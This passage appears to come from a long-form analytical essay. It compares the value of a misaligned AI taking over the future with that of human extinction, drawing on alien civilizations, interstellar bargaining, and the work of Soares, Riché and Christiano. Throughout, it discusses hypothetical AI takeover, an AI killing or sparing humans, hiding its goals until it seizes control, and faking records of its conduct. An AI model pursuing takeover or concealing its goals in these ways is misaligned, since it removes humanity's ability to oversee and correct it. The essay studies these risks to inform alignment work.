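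Anyone the AI met later would also have trouble checking how it had behaved. A civilization that looked content from a distance might be living under duress, and faking records might take fewer resources than providing real welfare. If every expander expected such fraud, evidence of kindness would not benefit the AI. The AI's treatment of Earth would matter too. The same caution might lead it to spare some humans during a takeover, but if it had killed them all, it would already have that to hide when it reached its first alien civilization.

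The weight the AI gave to all this would depend on its decision theory. Under causal decision theory, it would spare the civilization only if it expected doing so to cause some benefit. Under evidential decision theory, it might also treat its own restraint as evidence that similar AIs elsewhere would show restraint, including towards anything it valued in their territory. If it used SSA and concluded that no other expander was within reach, most of the reasons that depend on civilizations it had not met would disappear.

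These arguments give some reason to hope that a civilization the AI finds would survive, but not that it would remain free. To preserve a civilization, the AI might leave it a planet, confine a small population, or keep only recordings and frozen embryos. Even if the AI left it a planet, the AI would control the rest of the galaxy. The harshest of these forms of preservation could be worse for the civilization's members than a quick death.

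### Meeting an equal

If expanding civilizations are common, the AI would eventually meet one whose technology matched its own. Neither side would likely have an easy way to destroy a rival spread over thousands of galaxies, so both could benefit from an agreement.

Suppose two AIs both want 100 galaxies on their border. A war would ruin 20 of them and give the winner the remaining 80. If each side has an even chance of winning, each can expect 40 on average from fighting. Both would do better with any peaceful split that gives each side more than 40, such as 50 and 50 or 45 and 55.

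They could also gain by trading. If one AI mainly wanted energy for computing and the other mainly wanted metal, they could share every system along the border. One would take most of the starlight and the other most of the planets, and both would get more of what they wanted than if they had split the systems evenly. The real returns from trade are unknown, but the Center on Long-Term Risk explores them with a simple formula for how much a civilization gets back per unit of resources it puts in. Under one assumption, 37% of the territory that expanders hold would offer a profitable trade, and 14% would offer at least twice what the civilization could produce by itself. Under a more favourable assumption, the figures are about 90% and 82%.

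Some of this trade could benefit others. A neighbour that cared about flourishing lives might give a misaligned AI some of its resources in exchange for making room for such lives. That would raise u, the value of what the AI does with its space, even if the AI cared about nothing worthwhile. The neighbour would have fewer resources left, so the overall gain would be smaller than the improvement inside the AI's territory.

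Agreements can fail even when both sides would benefit. Each AI's information about the other's distant territory would be millions of years old, so both might expect to win a war. Each might also fear that the other would sign a treaty and then use the peace to prepare an attack. Some goals make a bargain impossible, for example if one AI wants space to stay empty and the other wants to fill it.

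AIs might be better than human governments at establishing trust. They might be able to inspect each other's programs, or jointly build a third AI that both trusted to draw and enforce the border. But an AI that opened its program to a stranger would reveal its weaknesses, and neither could safely rule out that the other was more advanced and able to show it a convincing fake.

Defenders would have some advantages. They could draw on the energy of whole stars, while invaders would have only what they carried between galaxies. If an attack came from a million light years away at 99% of light speed, light from the launch would arrive about 10,000 years before the attackers did. But destroying a target would be much easier than capturing it, since a kilogram at 80% of light speed would hit with the energy of about 14 megatons of TNT.

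A defender could also threaten to ruin whatever it was about to lose. Suppose an attacker would have to use up resources worth 20 galaxies to conquer 100. If the defender could make 90 of those 100 useless first, the attacker would use up 20 galaxies' worth of resources to gain 10. The AI could make this threat believable by leaving machines in each system with orders that nobody could change.

A defender's threat to destroy its own resources has physical limits. Blowing apart a star like the Sun would take as much energy as the star gives off in tens of millions of years, so the defender would mostly be limited to wrecking machines and planets, and a patient attacker could reuse the rubble. The threat would also fail against an attacker that wanted to remove a rival and did not care about the rival's resources. If the machines meant to carry out the threat acted by mistake, they could ruin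 whole galaxies without any attack.

The Center on Long-Term Risk considers an extreme conflict in which every expander within reach fights for everything. Each one's chance of winning is proportional to the space it already holds. The winner gets all the space it could have reached alone, and the others lose everything. Suppose ten equal civilizations each hold 10% of a region, and each could have reached 30% of it alone. A war gives each a 10% chance of holding 30%, or 3% on average, which is an expected loss of 70% of what it had. Much of the region ends up with no owner, because the expansion of the universe keeps the winner from reaching much of what the losers held.

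The model leaves out bargaining, alliances and partial victories, so it does not predict how civilizations would behave. But it shows how conflict could spread the harm from a takeover beyond the space that an AI from Earth would reach first. A misaligned AI that fought its neighbours could deprive them of galaxies it could never have reached itself. An aligned civilization that fought could do the same, so conflict adds to the loss from takeover only if a misaligned AI would be more likely to start a war or worse at avoiding one. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks its results are mainly useful for designing advanced AI, because an AI's values and commitments could become permanent long before it met another civilization. It suggests that people who want to influence the far future might try to make AI systems less likely to end up in such conflicts.

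## How much alien futures are worth beside an AI's

When a misaligned AI takes a galaxy that aliens would have settled, the loss depends on what each would do with it. The comparison of takeover and extinction uses a for the value an alien civilization creates per unit of space and u for the value a misaligned AI creates. Both are measured on a scale where humanity's descendants would create 1 if alignment succeeded. Setting a at 0.5 and u at 0 keeps the arithmetic simple, but both are placeholders. Some people put a not far below 1, others put it below 0.01, and on some ethical views both numbers are negative.

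### Soares's ranking

In 2022 Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, ranked four ways the future could go. From best to worst, they are:

1. Humanity aligns a superintelligence and uses it to shape the future.
2. Humanity carries on without ever building a superintelligence.
3. A random alien species does whatever it would want on reflection with this part of the universe.
4. A misaligned AI from Earth takes over.

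He guesses that humanity would do orders of magnitude worse without superintelligence than with it, and that a random alien species would do orders of magnitude worse than that, though still much better than an empty universe.

Soares gives probabilities for these futures but calls them off-the-cuff guesses made without a model. He is practically certain that humans will achieve at least 95% of the future's potential value if they align a superintelligence. If a misaligned AI takes over, he gives a 90% chance that the universe will contain almost no conscious experience and a 10% chance that the result will be good on balance. He thinks humans without superintelligence would probably meet someone who had it. He gives a 50% chance that evolved aliens overpower them, a 30% chance that a misaligned AI built by aliens does, and a 20% chance that humans keep control. Combining these cases, he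 gets roughly a 3% chance of a near-perfect future, 36% of a less perfect but good one, 15% of a mediocre one with conscious beings, 42% of a mediocre one without them, and 3% of a bad one.

The top and bottom of the ranking depend partly on definitions. In Soares's first future, humans have solved every problem in aiming a superintelligence at what they would ideally want, which leaves little room for it to go badly. If an AI happened to do what people wanted without any effort on their part, he and his collaborator Rob Bensinger would call it aligned by default, so such luck doesn't count in favour of misaligned AI. The gap between aliens and misaligned AI is more informative, because it depends on claims about how minds acquire their values.

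### Why aliens might do better than an AI

Soares expects evolved aliens to have more in common with humans than a misaligned AI would, because the process that produced them would be more like human evolution. He traces human concern for others to ancestors who depended on people outside their families, were not clever enough to work out how each favour would affect their reproductive success, and developed too quickly for natural selection to reduce their generosity. People can therefore care about strangers and animals, and perhaps even about aliens who do not care about them.

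A species that lacked one of these features might be much less kind. Soares tentatively guesses that many aliens would be grudging trading partners who would kill us if we were weaker, and that a smaller number would be friendly. He still ranks aliens above AI because evolution favours whatever persists and spreads, whereas he expects training to give an AI goals that grow out of being good at tasks its developers chose. He doubts that developers could fix this by putting AIs in a simulated ecosystem and rewarding the ones that multiplied, since neither the minds nor the environment would match those that produced human kindness.

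He also argues that a good future has to get many things right at once, which a random set of goals is unlikely to do. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) similarly treats a near-ideal future as fragile and considers that its value may be the product of several factors. Suppose humanity's descendants score 70% on each of five factors and an alien civilization scores 50%. The products are 17% and 3%, so a would be about 0.19 on a scale where the human future counts as 1. If value multiplies this way, aliens could be fairly similar to us in every respect and still create much less value.

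Many aliens may also have no conscious experience. To show that power does not require consciousness, Soares imagines a machine that takes random actions and resets time whenever the resulting future is not full of paperclips. The machine would overcome every obstacle without thinking. Nobody could build it, but natural selection also produces ingenious designs without experiencing anything. Soares suspects that human consciousness was an accident of our evolutionary history. He puts the odds that many advanced alien species are conscious, rather than few, at 1 to 2 or 1 to 3, and gives a one-in-four chance that his picture of consciousness contains a huge mistake. He is more confident about AI, giving a 90% chance that if someone produced hundreds of unrelated superintelligences, fewer than 1% of them would be conscious.

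The time machine example shows that something can, in principle, be powerful without being conscious, but it doesn't show how common this is. To estimate that, Soares relies on a partial theory of consciousness that he does not set out, so nobody else can check his odds.

If he is right about the large drops, takeover is worse than extinction, but only by a tiny fraction of what is at stake. Suppose a is 0.001, u is a hundredth of that, and others would have occupied 64% of the space (q = 0.64). Extinction is then worth 0.00064 per unit of space and takeover 0.00001. Extinction leaves 64 times as much value as takeover, but both lose more than 99.9% of the value of success. Someone who shared these views would care a great deal about alignment, but very little about which of the two disasters followed if it failed.

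### The case for similar value

Riché defends his similarity hypothesis in *The Convergent Path to the Stars*, which begins from the mediocrity principle. If nothing we know distinguishes humanity from other civilizations, we should expect our future to be about as good as theirs.

Riché argues that what we know about humanity hardly helps to predict what its descendants will do billions of years from now. Suppose half of all expanding civilizations turn out kind and create 1 unit of value each, while the rest create 0.5, and that what we know about humans raises their chance of turning out kind from 50% to 55%. The expected value is then 0.775 for humanity and 0.75 for the average alien civilization. Aliens create about 97% as much value as humanity in expectation, even though kind civilizations create twice as much as unkind ones. Riché's speculative guess for this ratio is 95% to 99%,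 and he uses a slightly more cautious 90% in his calculations.

These percentages compare averages that include expansions by misaligned AI. If two thirds of the expansions from Earth would be aligned, as in his optimistic scenario, their average value is 0.67. Aliens who do 90% as well then have an a of 0.6, which is still far above any value Soares has in mind.

"The Convergent Path to the Stars" adds that the aliens who matter are a narrow group. It concentrates on the smallest set of individuals whose characteristics would give most of the information needed to predict what their civilization does in space. On Earth, this might be the ten most influential people in AI, or the top 10,000 if power is more spread out. Such people are the winners of a long series of contests:

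- Life based on one kind of chemistry, probably carbon and water, produces expanding civilizations sooner and far more often than any other.
- Planets with the right size, climate and geology produce most of them.
- One species on each planet reaches technology first and shuts out the rest.
- Some regions have better land, energy and trade routes, and some states encourage science and economic freedom.
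- Companies that succeed early in the digital economy gain the money and computing power to build AI.

Each contest eliminates some possible values. Biological contests favor social animals that learn from one another, and similar problems may push their cultures towards similar moral rules. Species that expand earlier also take more space, so those that follow the fastest route to technology count for even more.

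The evidence for the last two contests is the weakest, because Riché infers them from the history of a single planet. He also does not estimate how much each contest narrows the range, and he leaves the arguments against his position out of the post. Even if the range is narrow, the contests select for whatever wins, which is sometimes generosity and sometimes ruthlessness. If ruthlessness usually wins, humans and aliens might create similar value mainly because neither creates much.

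Reasoning might also make minds that started out different more alike. Bentham's Bulldog (2026) proposes in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that people entrust most high-stakes decisions to AIs whose values shift as they reflect, once people have made them aligned, coherent and well tested. If reflection reliably improved values, it might improve those of many alien civilizations too. MacAskill argues against counting on such moral convergence. Soares also rejects the idea of a standard "written in the stars" that every mind would find, and thinks our idea of a good outcome can only come from values that humans already have in some form.

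*Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) suggests that self-interest could have a similar effect. An advanced civilization or AI that gains almost nothing from extra resources loses little by giving or trading them away, and a history of cooperation would incline it to do so. This applies to an AI whose goal is to answer a limited set of questions, but not to one whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, because the billionth galaxy is as useful to it as the first.

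Both arguments would raise u as well as a. If reflection or diminishing returns made almost any powerful mind decent, they would make a misaligned AI decent too, and it would matter less whether the AI or aliens got the galaxies.

### Whether human origin should count

Much of the disagreement between Soares and Riché is about which standard to use for valuing futures. Welfarists judge a future only by how well the lives of sentient beings go, so they value a happy alien as much as an equally happy human. By that standard, it seems odd to value humanity's descendants more just because they are ours.

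Soares agrees that aliens' welfare matters for its own sake, but he replies that caring about everyone is itself a value that humans have and other species might not. Someone with that value should care who controls a galaxy, because some species would fill it with flourishing lives and others would overrun every weaker species they met. He compares this to a citizen wanting their country to treat foreigners fairly, a wish that is the citizen's own but does not make them a nationalist.

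This shows that a standard can value all beneficiaries equally and still favor some rulers over others. If humans are more likely than aliens to promote welfare, a strict welfarist should prefer that humans get the space. But evidence for that comparison is scarce, because humans are the only species we can study that might expand into space, and we have not yet done so.

On views that value more than welfare, the value of aliens also depends on who else is around. Soares thinks people would be better off for meeting aliens, even if it meant giving up some territory, and that much of an alien civilization's value might come from its dealings with ours. That part of the value is lost in both extinction and takeover, since no humans would be left to meet them. When comparing those outcomes, a is therefore the value of aliens on their own, which is lower by his account.

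### An AI that learned from humans

Soares ranks misaligned AI last because he expects it to share less with us than aliens would, but it could share more. Aliens would have evolved under some of the same general pressures as us but would share none of our history, whereas language models learn from a vast amount of human writing, including what people have said about love, fairness and cruelty. Such an AI might keep many human values even if it didn't acquire exactly the ones its developers intended.

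*Analyzing the Moral Value of Unaligned AIs* argues that people dismiss this possibility because they picture a stereotype, usually an AI that wants only to make paperclips. They then assume that any AI will have alien or random preferences unless developers make extraordinary efforts to prevent it. The evidence that this stereotype influences people is an informal Twitter poll. The stereotype may explain their opinions, but it cannot show what unaligned AIs would want.

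In *Thinking About Morally Valuable Unaligned AI* (2018), the AI researcher Paul Christiano describes a thought experiment in which people study simulated civilizations to work out which would make good successors to humanity. He warns against concluding too quickly that it would be good for an AI to inherit the world because it deserves moral consideration. Many people believe animals deserve consideration without wanting to put them in charge. Christiano allows that an unaligned AI could be a good successor, but concludes that an aligned one would still be better.

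Christiano calls an AI "aligned" if it is trying to do what its operator wants. An AI that is unaligned in this narrow sense might still have excellent values. If "aligned" instead means having the goals people would want on reflection, that AI may be aligned, and some of the apparent disagreement is only about the word.

A greater difficulty is that the AI has seized permanent control, which is evidence about its values. Suppose half of all advanced AIs absorb a humanlike concern for others. If 10% of those would take over given the chance, compared with 50% of the rest, only one takeover in six would be by an AI with that concern. If such an AI is worth 0.6 and the others are worth nothing, u is 0.1, whereas the average for all advanced AIs is 0.3. Learning from humans could therefore make AIs much better on average while only slightly improving the ones that take over.

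Similarity also has a danger, which Soares points out in the case of aliens. A mind that shares some human concerns is more likely to create both what we value most and what we most want to avoid. An AI with no interest in conscious minds would probably make few of them, while one that had learned from people might make many and treat them badly. Soares thinks the overlap makes aliens better than misaligned AI on balance. In an online discussion, one participant guessed that a future under an AI's values would be worth about a ninth of one under his own ideals, leaving trade aside, and another thought its value would probably be negative.

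### Aliens' own alignment failures

Aliens who build AI could lose control of it too, and their AI might then settle the galaxies in their place. If f is the share of alien expansions run by misaligned AI, w is the value of an alien expansion that its makers still control, and m is the value of one they do not, then

a = (1 − f)w + fm

Soares's wild guess is that a third of technologically advanced species accidentally destroy themselves with misaligned AI. That would lower a from 0.5 to 0.33 if w is 0.5 and m is 0. With the same q of 0.64, extinction is worth qa, or about 0.21 per unit of space. If instead 90% of alien expansions are misaligned, it is worth 0.03.

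Assuming that alien AIs are worth nothing makes sense only if a misaligned AI from Earth is worth nothing too. If the two are equally good, so that m equals u, takeover is worse than extinction when

u < q(1 − f)w / (1 − qf)

The last column of the table gives this limit.

| Alien expansions run by misaligned AI (f) | a, if those AIs are worth nothing | Value of extinction, qa | Highest u at which takeover is still worse, if alien AIs are as good as Earth's |
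|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| One third | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| Half | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 90% | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.08 |

The invented AI above, with a u of 0.1, would be worse than extinction in the first three rows and better in the last.

Failures that don't lead to expansion should not count towards f, because they take no space. Suppose a third of species lose control of their AI, but only half of those AIs expand. Alien expansions then come from the two thirds of species that keep control and the one sixth whose misaligned AIs expand, so a fifth of them are misaligned. That raises a from 0.33 to 0.4, and the value of extinction from 0.21 to 0.26.

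### What a failure on Earth implies about aliens

A takeover on Earth would be evidence that alignment is hard, and if it is hard for us, it is probably hard for others. Suppose there is a 50% chance that alignment is easy and 10% of civilizations fail at it, and a 50% chance that it is hard and 90% fail. Before anyone on Earth has tried, the expected failure rate is 50%, so *a* = 0.25 and the value of extinction is 0.16. If humanity then fails, the probability that alignment is hard rises to 90% and the expected failure rate rises to 82%, so *a* = 0.09 and the value of extinction is less than 0.06.

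The lower figure is the right one for judging how bad a takeover would be, because takeovers happen mostly in worlds where aliens fail at alignment too. Pessimists about alignment therefore have less reason than optimists to think a takeover would deprive aliens of a good future, though they have more reason to expect a takeover.

If humanity failed to align AI because no mind of roughly human intelligence could have done it in time, its failure is strong evidence that aliens would fail too. If it failed because companies and governments rushed, its failure is weaker evidence about a species that could take its time. Soares calls alignment "hard but not that hard" and guesses that a fair number of species are smarter, more coherent or better coordinated than humans when they reach our level of technology. A hive-minded species, for example, might see no reason to hurry.

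If Riché is right about convergence, aliens would have less of an advantage. The contests that put a few competitive companies in charge of AI on Earth would tend to do the same elsewhere, so the builders of AI on other planets would also be in a hurry. Riché's conclusion that human extinction loses little depends on aliens resembling humans, but that resemblance also makes a human failure stronger evidence that aliens would fail too.

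Competition between planets would give a species little reason to hurry, since spending an extra million years on alignment would lose it only about 0.02% of the galaxies within its reach, by Ord's calculation for Earth. The pressure to hurry comes from rivals at home, who may be only months behind. A species that had settled its internal rivalries before it invented AI could therefore take as long as it needed and still claim nearly all the galaxies it could reach.

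### When empty space is better

On suffering-focused views, preventing suffering matters more than creating happiness, so an expansion into space could be worse than leaving it empty. Whether displacing another civilization is good then depends on which expansion would involve less suffering.

Tomasik points out in an essay on his website, Reducing Suffering, that even if humans were more compassionate than the aliens they displaced, they might also create more of what we recognize as sentience. On this view, that counts against humans, because there would be more minds that can suffer. He adds that humans might be able to stop crueller aliens, preferably through diplomacy, but that conflict between them could also cause terrible suffering.

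The same calculation applies when the values are negative. Suppose each unit of space is worth −0.2 if humans succeed and fill it, and −0.3 if aliens fill it, so humans cause a third less suffering per unit. With q still at 0.64, extinction is worth 0.64 × −0.3, or −0.19. Human success is then slightly worse than extinction, because humans would fill space that aliens would have left empty. For success to be better, humans would have to cause less than 64% as much suffering per unit of space as aliens.

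Soares regards a universe of unconscious machinery as close to a total loss, but it looks very different from this point of view. If a misaligned AI that builds such a universe is worth −0.05, because a few of its programs suffer, takeover is the best of the three outcomes for the distant future. This ranking leaves out the people the AI would kill on Earth and relies on a very uncertain guess about machine consciousness. If the AI ran vast numbers of suffering minds as a by-product of its work, as Gloor fears, u might be −0.5, and takeover would be much worse than the other two outcomes.

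*The Expected Value of Extinction Risk Reduction Is Positive*, by Brauner and Grosse-Holz, reaches a more hopeful conclusion about human survival, though parts of its argument assume the total view. Anthony DiGiovanni has disputed the conclusion in a reply. Even people who agree about what will happen can disagree about whether it is good, because they weight suffering differently. If an expansion creates 1,000 units of happiness and 100 of suffering, the total is +900 if the two count equally, but −1,000 if a unit of suffering matters 20 times as much as a unit of happiness.

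### What evidence could settle

Humanity's attempts at alignment will provide evidence about f, the rate of alien failure. Experiments on AI systems could provide evidence about u by showing whether the systems keep values learned from human writing when those values conflict with other goals. They would reveal less about an AI that hid its goals until it took over.

Evidence about alien values is harder to get. Biologists can study how often sociality and care for unrelated individuals have evolved on Earth, and whether they tend to accompany intelligence. If these traits evolved independently in many distantly related lineages, Riché's argument for convergence is stronger. But all these lineages evolved on the same planet and only ours built a technological civilization, so even a clear pattern might not hold elsewhere.

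Whether an AI or an alien is conscious is partly an empirical question and partly a philosophical one. Soares warns that people readily see minds in stick figures, so a strong impression that an AI or an alien has feelings is poor evidence that it does. A well-supported theory of consciousness would help, but researchers would first have to agree on what counts as support.

No observation could show how much suffering should weigh against happiness, or whether a civilization without conscious experience has any value. Soares thinks people might decide on reflection that they prefer a universe full of unconscious evolved creatures, with their own histories and strange cultures, to an empty one. A welfarist who values only conscious lives would consider the two equally good.

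Suppose 30% of the aliens who keep control of their AI are conscious and worth 0.5 per unit of space, and a third of all alien expansions are run by AIs worth nothing. With the same q of 0.64, extinction is worth about 0.06 per unit of space if the unconscious aliens are worth nothing, and about 0.14 if they are worth 0.25. For an AI with a u of 0.1, takeover is therefore better than extinction in the first case and worse in the second, even though the only difference between the cases is the value placed on unconscious aliens and the facts about the aliens and the AI are the same.
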